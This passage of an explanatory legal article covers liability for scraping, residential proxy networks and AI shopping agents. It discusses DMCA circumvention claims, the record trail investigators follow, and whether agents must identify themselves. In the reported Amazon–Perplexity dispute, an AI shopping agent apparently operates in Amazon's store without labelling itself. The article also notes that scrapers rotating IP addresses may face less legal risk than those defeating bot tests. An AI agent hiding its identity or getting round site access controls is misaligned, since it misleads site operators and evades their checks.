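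Under this approach, the plaintiff doesn't have to show who entered a computer, which is the question in the Comet case. It also covers companies that supply the tools for bypassing. Damages can be large, because a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing without proof of what the plaintiff lost.

In the earlier example, scraping a page of search results was profitable only if p × L, the chance of being caught times the loss, was below about $0.0046. If L is $200, scraping becomes unprofitable once the chance of a successful claim exceeds about 1 in 43,000 per page. This assumes a court would count each page as a separate act, which a defendant would dispute.

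The theory faces serious objections. Anyone with a browser can read Google's results for free, so a defendant can argue that a bot test controls who reads the page and how fast, but not access to the work. Reddit faces a further objection because its users wrote the posts and Google built the bot test. Search results also contain many things that copyright doesn't protect, such as prices and facts.

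The type of defence also matters, because the DMCA defines an access control as something that requires information, or a process, approved by the copyright owner before the work becomes available. A CAPTCHA arguably fits that description. A limit of 100 requests an hour probably fits it less well, because the first 100 requests succeed without any such information or process. A scraper that only rotates IP addresses to stay under such limits may therefore be harder to sue than one that also defeats a bot test.

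### When is the proxy company responsible?

A proxy provider will argue that its customer is the one visiting the site. That argument is stronger for a provider that checks its customers and acts on complaints than for one that advertises ways past a particular site's defences. Under the DMCA, a company can be liable for marketing a service as a way to bypass access controls, even if the service has other uses.

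The proxy provider has a bigger legal problem with the household's device than with the website. It runs software on the television in Lyon, so it clearly accesses that computer. If the family never agreed, this is much closer to ordinary hacking than anything Comet did on Amazon. The US government's seizures of proxy networks focused on providers' control of devices. A household could argue that the provider accessed its television without permission, but a website can't easily make that argument because it doesn't own the television.

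If the family did agree to share its connection, the scope of that agreement still matters. Accepting a prompt that mentioned "unused bandwidth" might authorise relaying in general, but whether it also authorised relaying password attacks would be open to argument.

### The family whose address is in the log

In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced pirated copies of a film to an IP address and sued the man who paid for the internet connection. He ran an adult care home, where residents and visitors could also go online. The Ninth Circuit held that paying for the connection did not by itself make it plausible that he had copied the film.

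The family in Lyon has an even better defence, at least under a law like the CFAA that requires intent. Nobody in the flat requested the page or knew about the request. Someone who knowingly sells bandwidth faces more legal risk, especially if they keep the app running after hearing that customers use it for crime. They may also be breaking their contract with their internet provider.

But a good defence doesn't prevent the first letter or visit from the police, because investigators find the family's name first. The family's best evidence is the television itself, which may still contain the proxy code. An owner who resets the television to remove the code could destroy that evidence.

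To get past the household, an investigator needs a series of records:

| Record | Who has it | What it can identify | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address, time and port number | The shop | The household's connection | Many logs omit the port number, which the internet provider may need if homes share an address |
| Subscriber records | The internet provider | The person who pays for the connection | The provider may already have deleted them |
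| Relay and customer records | The proxy provider | The account that bought the traffic | The account may belong to a reseller |
| Payment records | A card company or cryptocurrency exchange | The person or company that paid | The card may be stolen |
| Task logs | The agent's operator | The user's account and instruction | The user may have signed up under a false name |

In the United States, a company can sue an unknown "John Doe" and ask the court to order an internet provider to name the subscriber. It may need a new order for each later step, perhaps in another country, while the next company's logs are expiring. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of working, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

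Reddit found a way around much of this. It says it created a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and that Perplexity's answers contained the post's content within hours. Like Cloudflare's test with new domains, this shows where the content ended up but not who sent the requests. Investigators would still need the records to identify somebody who buys boots with a stolen card, because that person has no product to test in this way.

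### Does an agent have to identify itself?

Amazon's terms require agents to act openly in its store, but neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a general law requiring an agent to identify itself to a website.

AI disclosure laws mostly protect people in conversation. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people interacting directly with them know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A shop's server isn't a person, so an agent that only loads pages and fills in forms seems to fall outside both laws. If an agent opened a chat with a human sales assistant, the EU rule could apply to that conversation, but the agent's page requests would still not need a label.

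Other rules are more relevant but cover only particular activities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks companies that sign it to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to give copyright holders information about those crawlers. The code is voluntary and concerns the collection of training data, so it does little about shopping agents. The US BOTS Act of 2016 prohibits getting around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. It doesn't require bots to declare themselves, so an undeclared bot could buy tickets within the limit without breaking the Act, and declaring itself would not exempt a bot that got around those measures.

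A site's own terms are therefore the closest thing to a general duty. Amazon's spokesperson defended such a duty by comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and respect a refusal. The comparison fits Muse, which buys things as a service for its users, better than it fits a browser on a user's own laptop. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Perplexity compared Comet's agent to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. The judges did not choose between the two companies' descriptions.

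Ropes & Gray sees growing interest in new federal and state legislation on agents. A law requiring agents to identify themselves would have given Amazon a direct claim over Comet's missing label, without a dispute over who accessed what. But it would also apply to consumer groups that check what prices anonymous shoppers see, unless legislators made an exception. Limiting the requirement to purchases and account changes would avoid most of this problem, because checking prices doesn't require buying anything.
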